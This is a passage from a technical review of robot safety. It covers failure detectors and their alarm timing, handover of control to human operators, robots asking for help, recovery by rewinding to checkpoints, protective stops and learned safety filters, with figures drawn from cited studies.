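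Published alarm times don't include $t_{\text{last}}$. They measure how much of the maximum run length has passed, and they count only failures that the detector caught. The cluster-distance method flagged every chair-pushing run almost immediately, successes included, and so achieved a perfect alarm time. In the same task, FIPER's average of 27 per cent corresponds to about the sixth planning step out of a possible 22. The average run lasted only eight steps, so an alarm that seems early by the published measure may leave little time to act. (Failed runs probably lasted longer than successful ones, which would leave more.)

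Some problems give no early sign. In the pretzel task, a twist in the rope showed only after the robot had put one end down and the rope sprang back. The full cup raises the same difficulty. Agia writes that Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that its detector caught 99 per cent of failures in simulation, with 3 per cent false alarms. But the median alarm came ten steps after the failure had begun. At ten steps a second, this would be a delay of one second, which is too late to prevent a cup from slipping but perhaps early enough to stop the robot from pushing the broken pieces around.

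The same paper found that detection was much harder on a physical robot. Its detector ranked failures above successes 70 and 60 per cent of the time on two physical tasks, compared with a median of 86 to 100 per cent on equally small samples of simulated runs. It attributes the difference to how long recording continued after a failure. In simulation, the robot carried on until the time limit, and about 65 per cent of the images from failed runs came after the failure had begun. On the physical robot, an operator stopped the run within about two seconds of the failure, so the share was only 9 to 14 per cent. A test that lets failed runs continue therefore gives the detector much evidence that would come too late to prevent harm.

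When failures are rare, most alarms can be false, even if every alarm comes in time. Suppose one run in a hundred fails, and a detector has FIPER's average rates of 91 per cent detection and 35 per cent false alarms. In 10,000 runs, it would catch 91 of the 100 failures and raise 3,465 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real. The false-alarm rate should be lower under familiar conditions, but even at 10 per cent, only about one alarm in twelve would be real. The detector would also miss nine failures, or about one in every 1,100 runs. That is far above the one-in-200,000 risk at which the cup robot should ask for help if a serious injury is possible.

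## Handing control to a person

A detector's alarm often goes to a person, who takes over the robot's controls and later gives them back. This handover has several stages, and a failure at any of them can cancel the benefit of a good detector.

| Stage | In the cup task | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to ask | The detector flags an odd grip, or the operator notices it | Nobody notices, or the robot asks all the time |
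| Alert | A sound and a camera image reach the operator | The operator is busy or no longer trusts the alarm |
| Grasp of the situation | The operator sees that the cup is tilting | The image doesn't show that the cup is full |
| Transfer of control | The operator's commands start to move the arm | The arm jumps because the operator's controller is in a different position |
| Correction | The operator levels the cup | The commands arrive late and the operator overcorrects |
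| Return to autonomy | The policy resumes | It resumes from an unfamiliar position and repeats the mistake |

### Who starts the handover

DAgger, described earlier, asks an expert to label the states a policy reaches, but the expert doesn't control the robot. In HG-DAgger ("HG" stands for "human-gated"), which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, the expert watches the policy, takes over when it gets into trouble, and returns control once the situation is safe. The expert's actions during these takeovers are added to the training data. In tests of driving past stationary cars, both in simulation and with a test vehicle, the resulting policies collided and left the road less often than those trained with behaviour cloning or ordinary DAgger. The researchers also recorded how much an ensemble of networks disagreed whenever the expert stepped in, and used these values to estimate which states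 were unsafe.

HG-DAgger requires a person to watch the whole run and react in time. EnsembleDAgger, from Menda and colleagues, also published in 2019, instead uses a rule to determine whether the policy or the expert acts. The policy keeps control only if several separately trained networks agree on the action and their average is close to the expert's action. The method did well on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot. However, checking the second condition requires the expert's action at every step, which a computer program can easily provide but a person would find exhausting.

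ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues presented in 2021, matches a robot's requests for help to the amount a person is willing to give. The robot asks for help when a state is novel, measured by disagreement among networks, or risky, meaning another network predicts a low chance of completing the task. If the person is willing to help in 5 per cent of states, the computer sets the thresholds so that about 5 per cent of recent states exceed them. With a person available to help, the robot completed every trial of a simulated peg-insertion task and a physical cable-routing task. In another study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Compared with the next-best method, ThriftyDAgger raised the robots' performance by 80 per cent and the participants' performance at the game by 58 per cent.

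A budget sets how often the robot asks for help, regardless of how often it needs help. If a new lamp makes 20 per cent of states risky but the thresholds keep adjusting to a 5 per cent budget, the robot acts alone in most of the risky states. Under the cost rule from the section on irreversible failures, the robot would instead ask more often, and the operator would have to handle the extra requests.

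More recent work applies these ideas to larger policies. Diff-DAgger, from Lee and colleagues, adapts robot-started handover to diffusion policies. The robot asks for help when its network is much worse at removing noise from its own planned action than from the training data. Developers also use takeovers started by people to improve models that already work fairly well. Physical Intelligence trained its π*0.6 model, announced in November 2025, on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from operators who took over during those attempts. The company reported that this more than doubled the rate of completed work on some of its hardest tasks and at least halved failures. Because the model learned from all three sources, the result doesn't show how much the takeovers contributed.

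### Questions from a language planner

The methods so far decide whether the next movement is safe. A robot may also need to ask what the person wants. KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Robots That Ask For Help*, does this for robots whose plans come from a large language model. One of their examples is an instruction to put the bowl in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are both on the counter. The method has four steps:

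1. The language model proposes several possible next actions, and the program adds an option for "none of these".
2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. The program discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold, as for the detectors in the previous section, but here the calibration data are scenarios with a known right answer. For each scenario, the program computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. Suppose there are 99 scenarios and the engineer wants the right option to survive step 3 at least 90 per cent of the time. The cut-off is then the 90th-smallest of the 99 values. If it is 0.8, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives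 0.6 to the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks.

This guards against a common kind of overconfidence. If the model often gives the right option a low probability, the calibration lowers the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. The guarantee still allows the right option to be excluded in one scenario in ten, and the robot may then put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking. As with the detectors, a stricter guarantee needs many more calibration runs and holds only under conditions similar to those runs.

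KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever the person chooses. The answer "the plastic one" tells the robot which bowl to move, but it doesn't help if the policy has never gripped a bowl of that shape. A robot therefore needs a separate check on its movements, even if its plan is certainly right.

### Whether current models ask

In KnowNo, a calibrated rule determines when to ask for help, so the language model doesn't have to detect its own uncertainty. Models do poorly when left to determine this themselves. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes ProactiveBench, a test of 22 models that process images and text. The tasks are impossible without help from a person, who might have to move an obstacle or supply another view. In one dataset, the models identified 98.3 per cent of objects in plain sight but only 8.2 per cent when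 blocks hid the objects, although they could have asked somebody to remove the blocks.

Some models appeared more willing to ask. The researchers then replaced the useful requests with senseless ones, such as rewinding the video in a task about a sketch, and these models chose them just as readily. A robot with this habit would ask many questions that did little to prevent failures. Training helped to some extent. The researchers rewarded two small models most for a correct answer and less for a sensible request, so that asking was the better choice only when the model was stuck. They then scored 37.4 and 38.6 per cent on the benchmark, compared with 34.0 per cent for the much larger o4-mini. These tests used images rather than robots, but a planner that guesses at a hidden object in an image would guess on a robot too.

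Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem either. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some AI agents that succeeded at 22 per cent of their tasks predicted 77 per cent success. The agents' estimates before starting distinguished successes from failures better than their reviews afterwards, even though they had less information beforehand. If the same is true of robots, a planner should decide whether to ask for help before the robot acts, which is also when help is most useful.

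A score for how well a model asks questions must penalise asking too often. *HiL Bench*, a test for software agents, applies the F1 score to questions, so both missed obstacles and needless questions lower the result. An agent that resolves four of five obstacles by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5 per cent. This makes sense for office work, but F1 is unsuitable for a robot with hot tea, because missing a danger is much worse than asking a needless question. A robot that asks about four of five dangers and nothing else would score 89 per cent, while a safer robot that asks about all five and adds five needless questions would score 67 per cent.

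*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a test of this ability for robots, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July 2026. The test evaluates a planner that gives tasks to a VLA. According to Google DeepMind, the planner must refuse tasks that break operating rules, trigger protective stops, keep the VLA from attempting infeasible or out-of-distribution tasks, and request human help when an instruction or scene is unclear. The announcement gives no scores for the benchmark, and Google DeepMind's model card for the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, refers readers to a separate safety technical report.

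Published results on related abilities are mixed. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planner correctly identified which fifth of a task a video frame came from 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Some of the errors may be off by only one fifth, but a planner with this accuracy will sometimes mistake a stalled task for a nearly finished one and not ask for help. The planner also identified the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, which can be long enough for a cup to overflow before the robot stops.

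Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists further values from the company's charts. ER 2 scored 60.0 per cent when it directed a real VLA and 74.0 per cent when it directed a person who operated the robot remotely. The person's better movements account for some of the difference, and people can also fill in what an instruction leaves out. Even so, more than a quarter of the score was still missing with a person at the controls. An operator who only carries out the planner's instructions may therefore be unable to rescue a bad plan, and a handover should let them change it. (According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the company announced a newer version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026.)

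### Three needless alarms in four

Suppose a robot fails in 2 per cent of its runs. Its detector catches 80 per cent of these failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other runs, which is better than most of the detectors in the previous section managed. In 1,000 runs, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run would fail | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Run would succeed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
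| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Of the 65 alarms, 49 (about three in four) are unnecessary. Four runs, or 0.4 per cent, fail without an alarm. These figures assume that the operator responds to every alarm, and experiments with people give reason to doubt that.

In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people alarms of varying reliability while they worked on another task. About 90 per cent of the participants roughly matched their responses to the share of alarms that were real. If a quarter were real, they answered about a quarter. An operator who did this with the robot, and couldn't tell real alarms from false ones, would answer 4 of the 16 real alarms, and 16 of the 20 failures would go ahead.

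Under these conditions, a less sensitive detector could prevent more harm. Suppose a higher threshold reduces detection to 60 per cent and false alarms to 1 per cent. The detector would then raise 12 real alarms and about 10 false ones. An operator who responded to 55 per cent of them, matching the share that are real, would stop between six and seven failures instead of four. This reverses the usual advice to lower the threshold when failures are dangerous. That advice remains sound if the operator can check an alarm quickly, for instance with an accompanying camera image, or if a rule requires a response to every alarm.

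Relying on a person to watch the robot, without the detector, would be a mistake because people overlook things more often when they are rare, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005. Participants searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Watching a moving robot differs from searching still images, but someone watching a robot that fails in 2 per cent of its runs is also looking for something rare. As the policy improves, failures become rarer and the observer probably becomes less likely to catch each one. This is a serious weakness of HG-DAgger's form of handover outside the laboratory.

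### Taking over in time

The best measurements of how quickly people take over control come from cars that drive themselves and then ask the driver to resume. A 2019 review of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking at something else, and faster if the request came as a sound or vibration. In a 2017 simulator study with no emergency, Eriksson and Stanton found that 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

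In the previous section's example, the cup robot's alarm comes after 9.5 seconds and the gripper opens after 18, which leaves 8.5 seconds for someone to take control. The average driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have time to spare, but the slowest would take control about 17 seconds after the cup had fallen. A system designed around the average would therefore give slower people too little warning. A remote operator may also take longer than a driver, who is already in the seat and can see the road, because the operator first has to find out which robot raised the alarm and what task it was doing.

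A person can also have control without understanding the situation. In 2013, Gold and colleagues compared drivers who had five seconds to take control before an obstacle with drivers who had seven. Those with less time reacted sooner but made worse decisions and checked their surroundings less. With the cup, an operator in a hurry might lower the arm to the nearest surface without noticing the child's hand there. A useful alert would show the last few seconds of video, the planned movement, and anything the camera can't capture, such as the force at the wrist.

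The transfer can cause an accident. If the operator's controller is 10 cm lower than the gripper, an arm that copies the controller's position will jerk downwards. The software can prevent this by using only changes in the controller's position since the transfer. It must also discard the rest of the policy's action chunk, or the arm will receive commands from two sources. Network delay is harder to remove. If the arm moves at 25 cm per second and the operator's picture is 0.2 seconds old, the gripper is 5 cm beyond where it appears to be.

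### One operator and several robots

A company saves little if every robot needs its own observer, so the economic case depends on sharing. Suppose each robot does 30 tasks an hour and raises alarms at the rate in the example above, 6.5 per cent. That makes 1.95 alarms an hour per robot. If each takes one minute to handle, ten robots keep an operator busy for about 20 minutes in every hour, which sounds comfortable. But an alarm that arrives while the operator is helping another robot has to wait. For alarms at random times, each with the same handling time $s$, the average wait is approximately

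$$W = \frac{\rho\, s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time during which the operator is busy.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait | Average wait without false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 6 seconds | 1 second |
| 10 | 33% | 14 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 20 | 65% | 56 seconds | 6 seconds |

The response time adds to this wait. With ten robots, the operator would often be too late to stop a gripper that opens 8.5 seconds after the alarm. False alarms cause most of the delay, so a false alarm from one robot can lead to harm at another.

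Distribution shift makes this worse because it can set off many alarms at once. If evening light affects 20 robots in the same building and they all call for help together, the last one waits 19 minutes. An operator who has just dismissed several harmless alarms may also dismiss one that signals a real problem.

Commercial services limit the problem by choosing what the person has to do. Plus One Robotics, a US company whose staff help warehouse robots remotely, has advertised that one person can support up to 50 robots. The helper typically marks a parcel in an image instead of steering the arm, so each request takes little time. The parcel can also wait on a conveyor until help arrives. At home, 1X offers remote help with its humanoid NEO, which it put on sale in October 2025. An employee can operate the robot for chores it hasn't learned, at a time the owner has agreed to. This provides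 skill that the policy lacks and, as at Physical Intelligence, recordings for later training. Because the sessions are scheduled, they can't help with sudden failures, such as a cup starting to slip from the robot's grip.

### Correction and return

After taking over, the operator has to solve the immediate problem and leave the robot in a position from which the policy can continue. If they free a jammed cup but hand back control with the gripper at an odd angle, the policy may fail again within seconds. In RaC, a method Hu and colleagues published in 2025, operators therefore move the robot back to a familiar state before demonstrating the step that went wrong. In the researchers' tests, which included hanging a shirt and sealing a container, policies trained this way did better than earlier methods while using about a tenth of the data.

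The robot also needs a rule for when to resume control. With a single threshold, a score hovering near it would switch control back and forth several times in a few seconds. ThriftyDAgger requests help when novelty or risk is high, but takes control back only once the policy's action is close to the person's and the estimated risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. A brief match can still be misleading, because almost any policy's actions would match the operator's while the cup moves through empty air, and the difficult part may come at the shelf. For irreversible steps, it's safer if the operator finishes the step and explicitly confirms the return of control, so that they don't let go of the controls while the robot is still waiting for commands.

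Corrections gradually improve the policy, but they can also make it look safer than it is. If 20 of every thousand runs would fail without help and operators rescue 15 of them, the logged failure rate is 0.5 per cent. The policy's own failure rate is still 2 per cent, which is the rate that matters when the network connection drops and operators can't intervene.

### What theory promises about asking for help

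Could a robot learn to need less and less help without ever causing a disaster on the way? Plaut and colleagues study this question for a learner, or agent, that faces a long series of situations. In each round $t$, it sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The value $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is therefore the product of these values. The agent's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the mentor:

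$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where $\pi^m(x_t)$ is the mentor's action.

In most learning theory, a learner succeeds if its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million meets that standard, since its error rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent. The standard doesn't suit tasks where every mistake is a catastrophe, because the first one ends the experiment.

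The agent never observes how risky its actions are, so it has to learn from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that answers carry over to similar situations, which they call local generalisation. If $x'$ is a situation that the agent has asked about, then using that answer in situation $x$ costs at most an amount proportional to the distance between them:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

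The first result is that, even with this assumption, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a constant rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe on some problems, although the mentor could avoid one with certainty. For example, a robot does 10,000 tasks of 1,000 equally common kinds, each with its own right action, and asks about only 100 kinds. In the 9,000 tasks of the other kinds, it guesses wrong half the time. Similarity between tasks keeps the chance of disaster to 1 in 1,000 for each wrong guess, but with about 4,500 wrong guesses, the robot has only about a 1 per cent chance of getting through all the tasks without a disaster.

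The second result is positive and requires a mentor who follows a rule from a known, learnable class. Suppose the operator carries a cup slowly whenever it weighs more than a certain amount, and the robot has to discover that amount. Each answer narrows the range in which the limit could lie. If the weights come from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, fewer and fewer cups fall in the remaining range, so the robot asks less often. An adversary who could choose every weight exactly could always pick one in that range. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of questions both approach zero as the number of rounds grows, if the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are spread out in this sense. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition, the result holds even for adversarial inputs.

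*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that can never start over and whose actions affect the situations they face later. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. Its average reward approaches the mentor's, and it becomes self-sufficient. But the guarantee can take extremely long to become useful. The bound on total regret after $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps for $n=1$ and about four million times as many for $n=10$. Describing a kitchen with a person in it would probably take far more than ten dimensions.

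Other assumptions can also fail on physical robots. The theory assumes that the mentor always responds to the same input with the same action, but an operator who knows that a cup is full will carry it differently from an empty one that looks the same to the robot. The agent must also know the class of rules that the mentor might follow, and nobody can write down such a class for everything an experienced operator does. Finally, the guarantee only compares the robot with its mentor, so a robot with a careless mentor may learn to be equally careless.

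The most demanding assumption in both papers is that the mentor's answer arrives before the agent acts, in any round and without delay. A robot that issues ten commands a second would need each answer within a tenth of a second, but drivers take several seconds to respond and a busy operator may take a minute. The robot can come closer to meeting this assumption by asking before it starts a step it can't interrupt, such as opening the gripper over the edge of the shelf, and holding still until the answer comes. This works only when holding still is safe.

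## Automatic stops, recovery and limits on motion

An operator who needs several seconds to respond can't stop an arm that will hit a hand in half a second, so the protection in such cases has to be automatic. The oldest kind restricts how the robot can move, whatever the policy commands.

### Limits outside the policy

A separate controller between the policy and the motors can cap the gripper's speed and the arm's force, hold each joint within a range of angles, and keep the arm inside a set workspace, such as the space above the table. A change in lighting, such as a new lamp, doesn't affect these limits, because the controller uses measurements at the joints instead of camera images.

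Slower movement makes collisions much less harmful because the energy of a moving mass is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. At 1 metre per second, 10 kg of robot arm carries 5 joules, but at a quarter of that speed it carries only about 0.3 joules. However, the limits cover only hazards that somebody has expressed as a speed, a force or a position, so an arm may stay within all of them while slowly tipping hot tea over a child's hand.

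Robots can also keep their distance from people. A laser scanner monitors the area around the arm and triggers a protective stop, an automatic halt, when somebody comes too close. The necessary distance depends on how quickly the arm can stop. If the arm moves at speed $v$, the sensor and controller take a time $t_d$ to react, and the brakes slow the arm at a rate $a$, it travels

$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

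before it stands still. At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², it travels 10 cm before the brakes act and another 10 cm while they do. The whole stop takes 0.3 seconds. A person walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, a usual assumption in machine safety, covers 48 cm in that time. The scanner must therefore react when the person is at least 68 cm away, plus a margin for measurement errors and outstretched hands.

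| Arm speed | Detection delay | Arm travels | Person walks | Minimum separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 3 cm | 24 cm | 27 cm |
| 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 20 cm | 48 cm | 68 cm |
| 2 m/s | 0.1 s | 60 cm | 80 cm | 1.4 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.85 s | 1.95 m | 3.28 m | 5.2 m |

The last row uses the time that CoMP, a detector described earlier, took for each decision with π0.5. A detector this slow may detect that a task is going wrong, but it can't replace a scanner.

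### When stopping causes harm

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. In category 0, the robot cuts power to the motors at once. In category 1, it brakes under control and then cuts the power. In category 2, it brakes but keeps the power on so the motors can hold their position.

Any of these usually leaves an arm harmless if it is bolted to a table and its brakes lock without power. A standing humanoid needs powered motors to stay upright. If a 35 kg humanoid loses power and its centre of mass drops by 60 cm, the fall releases about 206 joules, some forty times the energy of the arm above. Leaving the power on can also be dangerous, as with the Unitree robot that thrashed on the ground after losing its balance. A controlled crouch would be safer than either, but it takes time and a working balance controller, which may be what failed.

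A hard stop can be dangerous even for a fixed arm if the arm is holding something. When an arm carrying a cup of tea at 1 m/s brakes at 5 m/s², the surface of the tea tilts by about 27 degrees. In a cup 8 cm wide, the tea rises about 2 cm at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. Braking at 1 m/s² would reduce the rise to 0.4 cm but lengthen the braking distance from 10 to 50 cm, so the engineer may have to choose between spilling the tea and hitting whatever is in the way.

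A tool can keep doing damage after the arm stops. A hot iron scorches the shirt beneath it, and a gripper that has pinned a hand to the table may keep pressing once its brakes lock. In both cases the arm has to move away, and the right direction depends on what the tool is doing. Lifting an iron is safe, but pulling back a hook that has caught in cloth tears the cloth. A single fallback is therefore rarely enough for a whole task.

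### Returning the arm to a checkpoint

A stop also leaves the task unfinished, often with the robot still in the situation that caused the trouble. Rewind-IL, which Zheng and colleagues released in April 2026, moves the arm back to an earlier stage so that the policy can try again. Before use, a vision-language model goes through videos of the demonstrations and picks out checkpoints, such as the moment just after the gripper closes on an object. For each checkpoint, a program stores the policy's internal features from a typical demonstration. During the task, it repeats these steps:

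1. It compares the current features with those of every checkpoint and records the commanded joint positions at the closest match.
2. It measures how much the policy's new plan differs from the plan of one step earlier.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold and the robot has passed a checkpoint, it sends the arm straight back to the joint positions recorded there.
4. It deletes the old plan, and the policy starts afresh.

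The researchers tested Rewind-IL with a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as putting a hammer in a drawer, with 20 runs per task. Without disturbances, it raised successes from 80 to 96 out of 120 runs. In a harder test, a person nudged objects or reopened drawers until a step had visibly failed. The ordinary policy succeeded in 22 of 120 runs, and the policy with Rewind-IL succeeded in 92.

Where the arm returned mattered more than the choice of detector. With a different detector but the same checkpoints, the robot still succeeded in 81 of the disturbed runs. When the arm backed up only until the alarm cleared, the robot succeeded in 25, because the arm was still on the path that had led to the failure.

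Rewind-IL moves the arm back to an earlier position but doesn't put objects back where they were. In the tests, the objects were still usable after the disturbances, so a second attempt could work. The arm also returns directly, which requires a clear path, and the robot had one in these tasks. For cluttered spaces, Zheng and colleagues suggest retracing the recorded movements or using a motion planner. They leave to future work the problem of checking the state of the scene before the arm returns.

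A robot that moved back before anything went wrong would avoid some of these problems. *SafeLoop* (2026) trains a network to estimate how likely a collision or a dropped object is, and how soon it would happen. A controller uses these estimates to choose whether to let the policy continue, save the current position as a checkpoint or move the arm back to a recent checkpoint. Across 24 simulated and three physical tasks, this reduced the number of hazardous cases by roughly 70 per cent without lowering task success. The remaining cases are still a large share if each one could injure somebody.

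### Returning to demonstrated positions

Going back to a checkpoint doesn't help if the object was in an unfamiliar place from the start. For this case, Gao and colleagues proposed object-centric recovery in a 2024 paper on out-of-distribution recovery. The robot first moves the object to where it was in the demonstrations, and then the original policy does the task.

The program tracks several points on the object and models where each one was during the demonstrations as a sum of $M$ bell-shaped distributions:

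$$p(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lambda_m\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$

If the average density at the object's current position is below a threshold, the program follows the gradient $\nabla p(x)$, the direction in which the density rises fastest. A second network turns the object's desired movement into arm commands. It learns from the original demonstrations, but with all positions expressed relative to the object, so gripping a bottle looks the same anywhere on the table. Once the density exceeds the threshold, the original policy takes over.

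| Task | Original policy, familiar positions | Original policy, unfamiliar positions | With recovery, unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block, simulated | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| Place a square part on a peg, simulated | 87% | 0% | 80% |
| Move a bottle to a plate, physical | 60% | 0% | 70% |

The recoveries can also serve as training data. After further training on 100 of them per simulated task, the original policy on its own succeeded from unfamiliar positions in 80 per cent of attempts on one task and 76 per cent on the other, and did no worse from familiar ones. The method needs a rigid object whose shape is already known. It also makes the robot handle the object once more, which is a drawback if the contents could spill.

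If the object can stay where it is, the robot only has to bring its gripper into a familiar position relative to it. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SID*, train a network to do this from two demonstrations per task. For an object at position $p$ and orientation $q$, as seen from the camera on the wrist, they measure the distance to each demonstrated view $j$ as

$$d_j = \sqrt{\left\|\frac{p-p_j}{\sigma_p}\right\|^2 + \left(\frac{\theta(q,q_j)}{\sigma_r}\right)^2}$$

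where $\theta$ is the angle between the two orientations, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_r$ set the relative weight of position and rotation. The network learns to output a step towards the nearest demonstrated view, with larger steps when the gripper is far away. In the closed-loop version, the robot then chooses among three actions:

1. If another part of the policy network rates the current view as familiar, the policy acts.
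2. If the view is unfamiliar but the program can locate the object reliably, the gripper moves towards the nearest demonstrated view.
3. Otherwise, the arm lifts to a preset position with a good view and looks again.

On six physical tasks with unfamiliar starting positions, SID succeeded in 86 to 92 per cent of trials, with 50 trials per task. π0.5, trained on 100 demonstrations per task, succeeded in 0 to 14 per cent. When people disturbed four of the tasks, SID succeeded in 82 to 88 per cent of trials, while a simpler version that couldn't return to the alignment step once the policy had started succeeded in 36 to 52 per cent. π0.5 began these disturbed trials from familiar positions and succeeded in 68 to 80 per cent, so SID's advantage was much smaller. Ma and colleagues note that their method doesn't model obstacles and that transparent objects are hard to locate.

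All these methods need a state from which the task can still succeed. A robot can close a reopened drawer or pick up a dropped sock, but it can't undo a spill, a cut in cloth or a burn. Playing its movements backwards would only return the arm to its earlier position. The robot may also miss damage, for example by returning to the checkpoint and refilling a cracked cup that looks intact. When damage can't be reversed or may go unnoticed, the protection has to act before the harmful step.

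### The last chance to avoid failure

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out. Its designer defines a failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened, using a function $\ell(s)$ that is negative in those states and positive elsewhere. But blocking only the last action before failure would often be too late, because the robot may already be moving too fast to stop. The filter therefore uses a value function,

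$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t)$$

which is the smallest margin the robot will have at any later time if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If $V(s)$ is zero or more, it can still avoid failure. If $V(s)$ is negative, failure is certain whatever the robot does.

Suppose an arm approaches a shelf at speed $v$, the remaining distance is $x$, and it can brake at rate $a$. Then

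$$V = x - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

An arm moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 5 m/s² takes 10 cm to stop. If it is 8 cm from the shelf, $V$ is −2 cm and a collision is unavoidable. Suppose the filter checks the arm ten times a second. At 25 cm it allows the policy's action, because the arm will then be 15 cm away, 5 cm more than it needs to stop. At 15 cm, the same action would bring the arm to 5 cm, where $V$ is −5 cm. The filter overrides the policy and brakes, and the arm stops 5 cm from the shelf.

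Some filters adjust the policy's action instead of replacing it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one such filter for VLAs. It encloses the gripper and each object in an ellipsoid, then changes the action as little as possible to keep the gripper clear of obstacles. If no safe action exists, it triggers an emergency stop, which has the drawbacks described earlier in the full-cup example.

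### Learning the filter from images

$\ell(s)$ is hard to write down for a bag whose contents are about to fall out. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn it from recordings. They use a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts the next latent state from the robot's action. They train a classifier on labelled images to identify which latent states show a failure. They then estimate $V$ by trial and error within the world model's predictions, without having to cause more failures on the physical robot.

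In a simulated task with blocks, this latent safety filter predicted at step 14, when two blocks began to tip, that they would fall. The failure classifier alone detected the failure only at step 28, when the blocks were lying on the table.

The researchers also had a physical arm lift an open bag of Skittles. They trained the filter on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifts without spills and 150 of lifts with spills. They applied it to a diffusion policy deliberately taught to lift the bag by the wrong end. The share of runs with a spill fell from 73.4 to 26.4 per cent, and in three of the four remaining spills only one sweet fell out. These rates are rough because each condition had only 15 runs. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled a single sweet with or without it.

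The filter still worked with bags of a different colour and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and had contents of a different weight. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the network recognised the new bags as similar objects but mispredicted how they would move, which is the same problem as with the full cup, except that here it affects the safeguard.

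Working from images also makes ordinary collision avoidance harder. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared filters given the exact positions of obstacles with filters given only images and an instruction. Both reduced collisions, but the robot completed fewer tasks with the image-based filters, and its collision rates stayed high on two tasks.

### When the filter meets an unfamiliar situation

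A filter that learns from data faces distribution shift just as the policy does. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training data contained no recordings of the car entering one of the forbidden areas. For such a move, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the filter would have allowed the move.

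Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement $u$. It treats a prediction with too much disagreement as a failure:

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

Here, $z$ is the latent state, $\epsilon$ is a threshold from conformal prediction and $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor. The filter now steers the robot away from known failures and from situations that the world model can't predict. In a simulated test with 1,000 starting positions, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack without toppling the top one.

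| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, also counting chance variation as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but one run in five still failed. The last version was slightly safer but left many more tasks unfinished, which may be acceptable if a failure would injure somebody. Seo and colleagues don't guarantee zero failures. They assume the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur.

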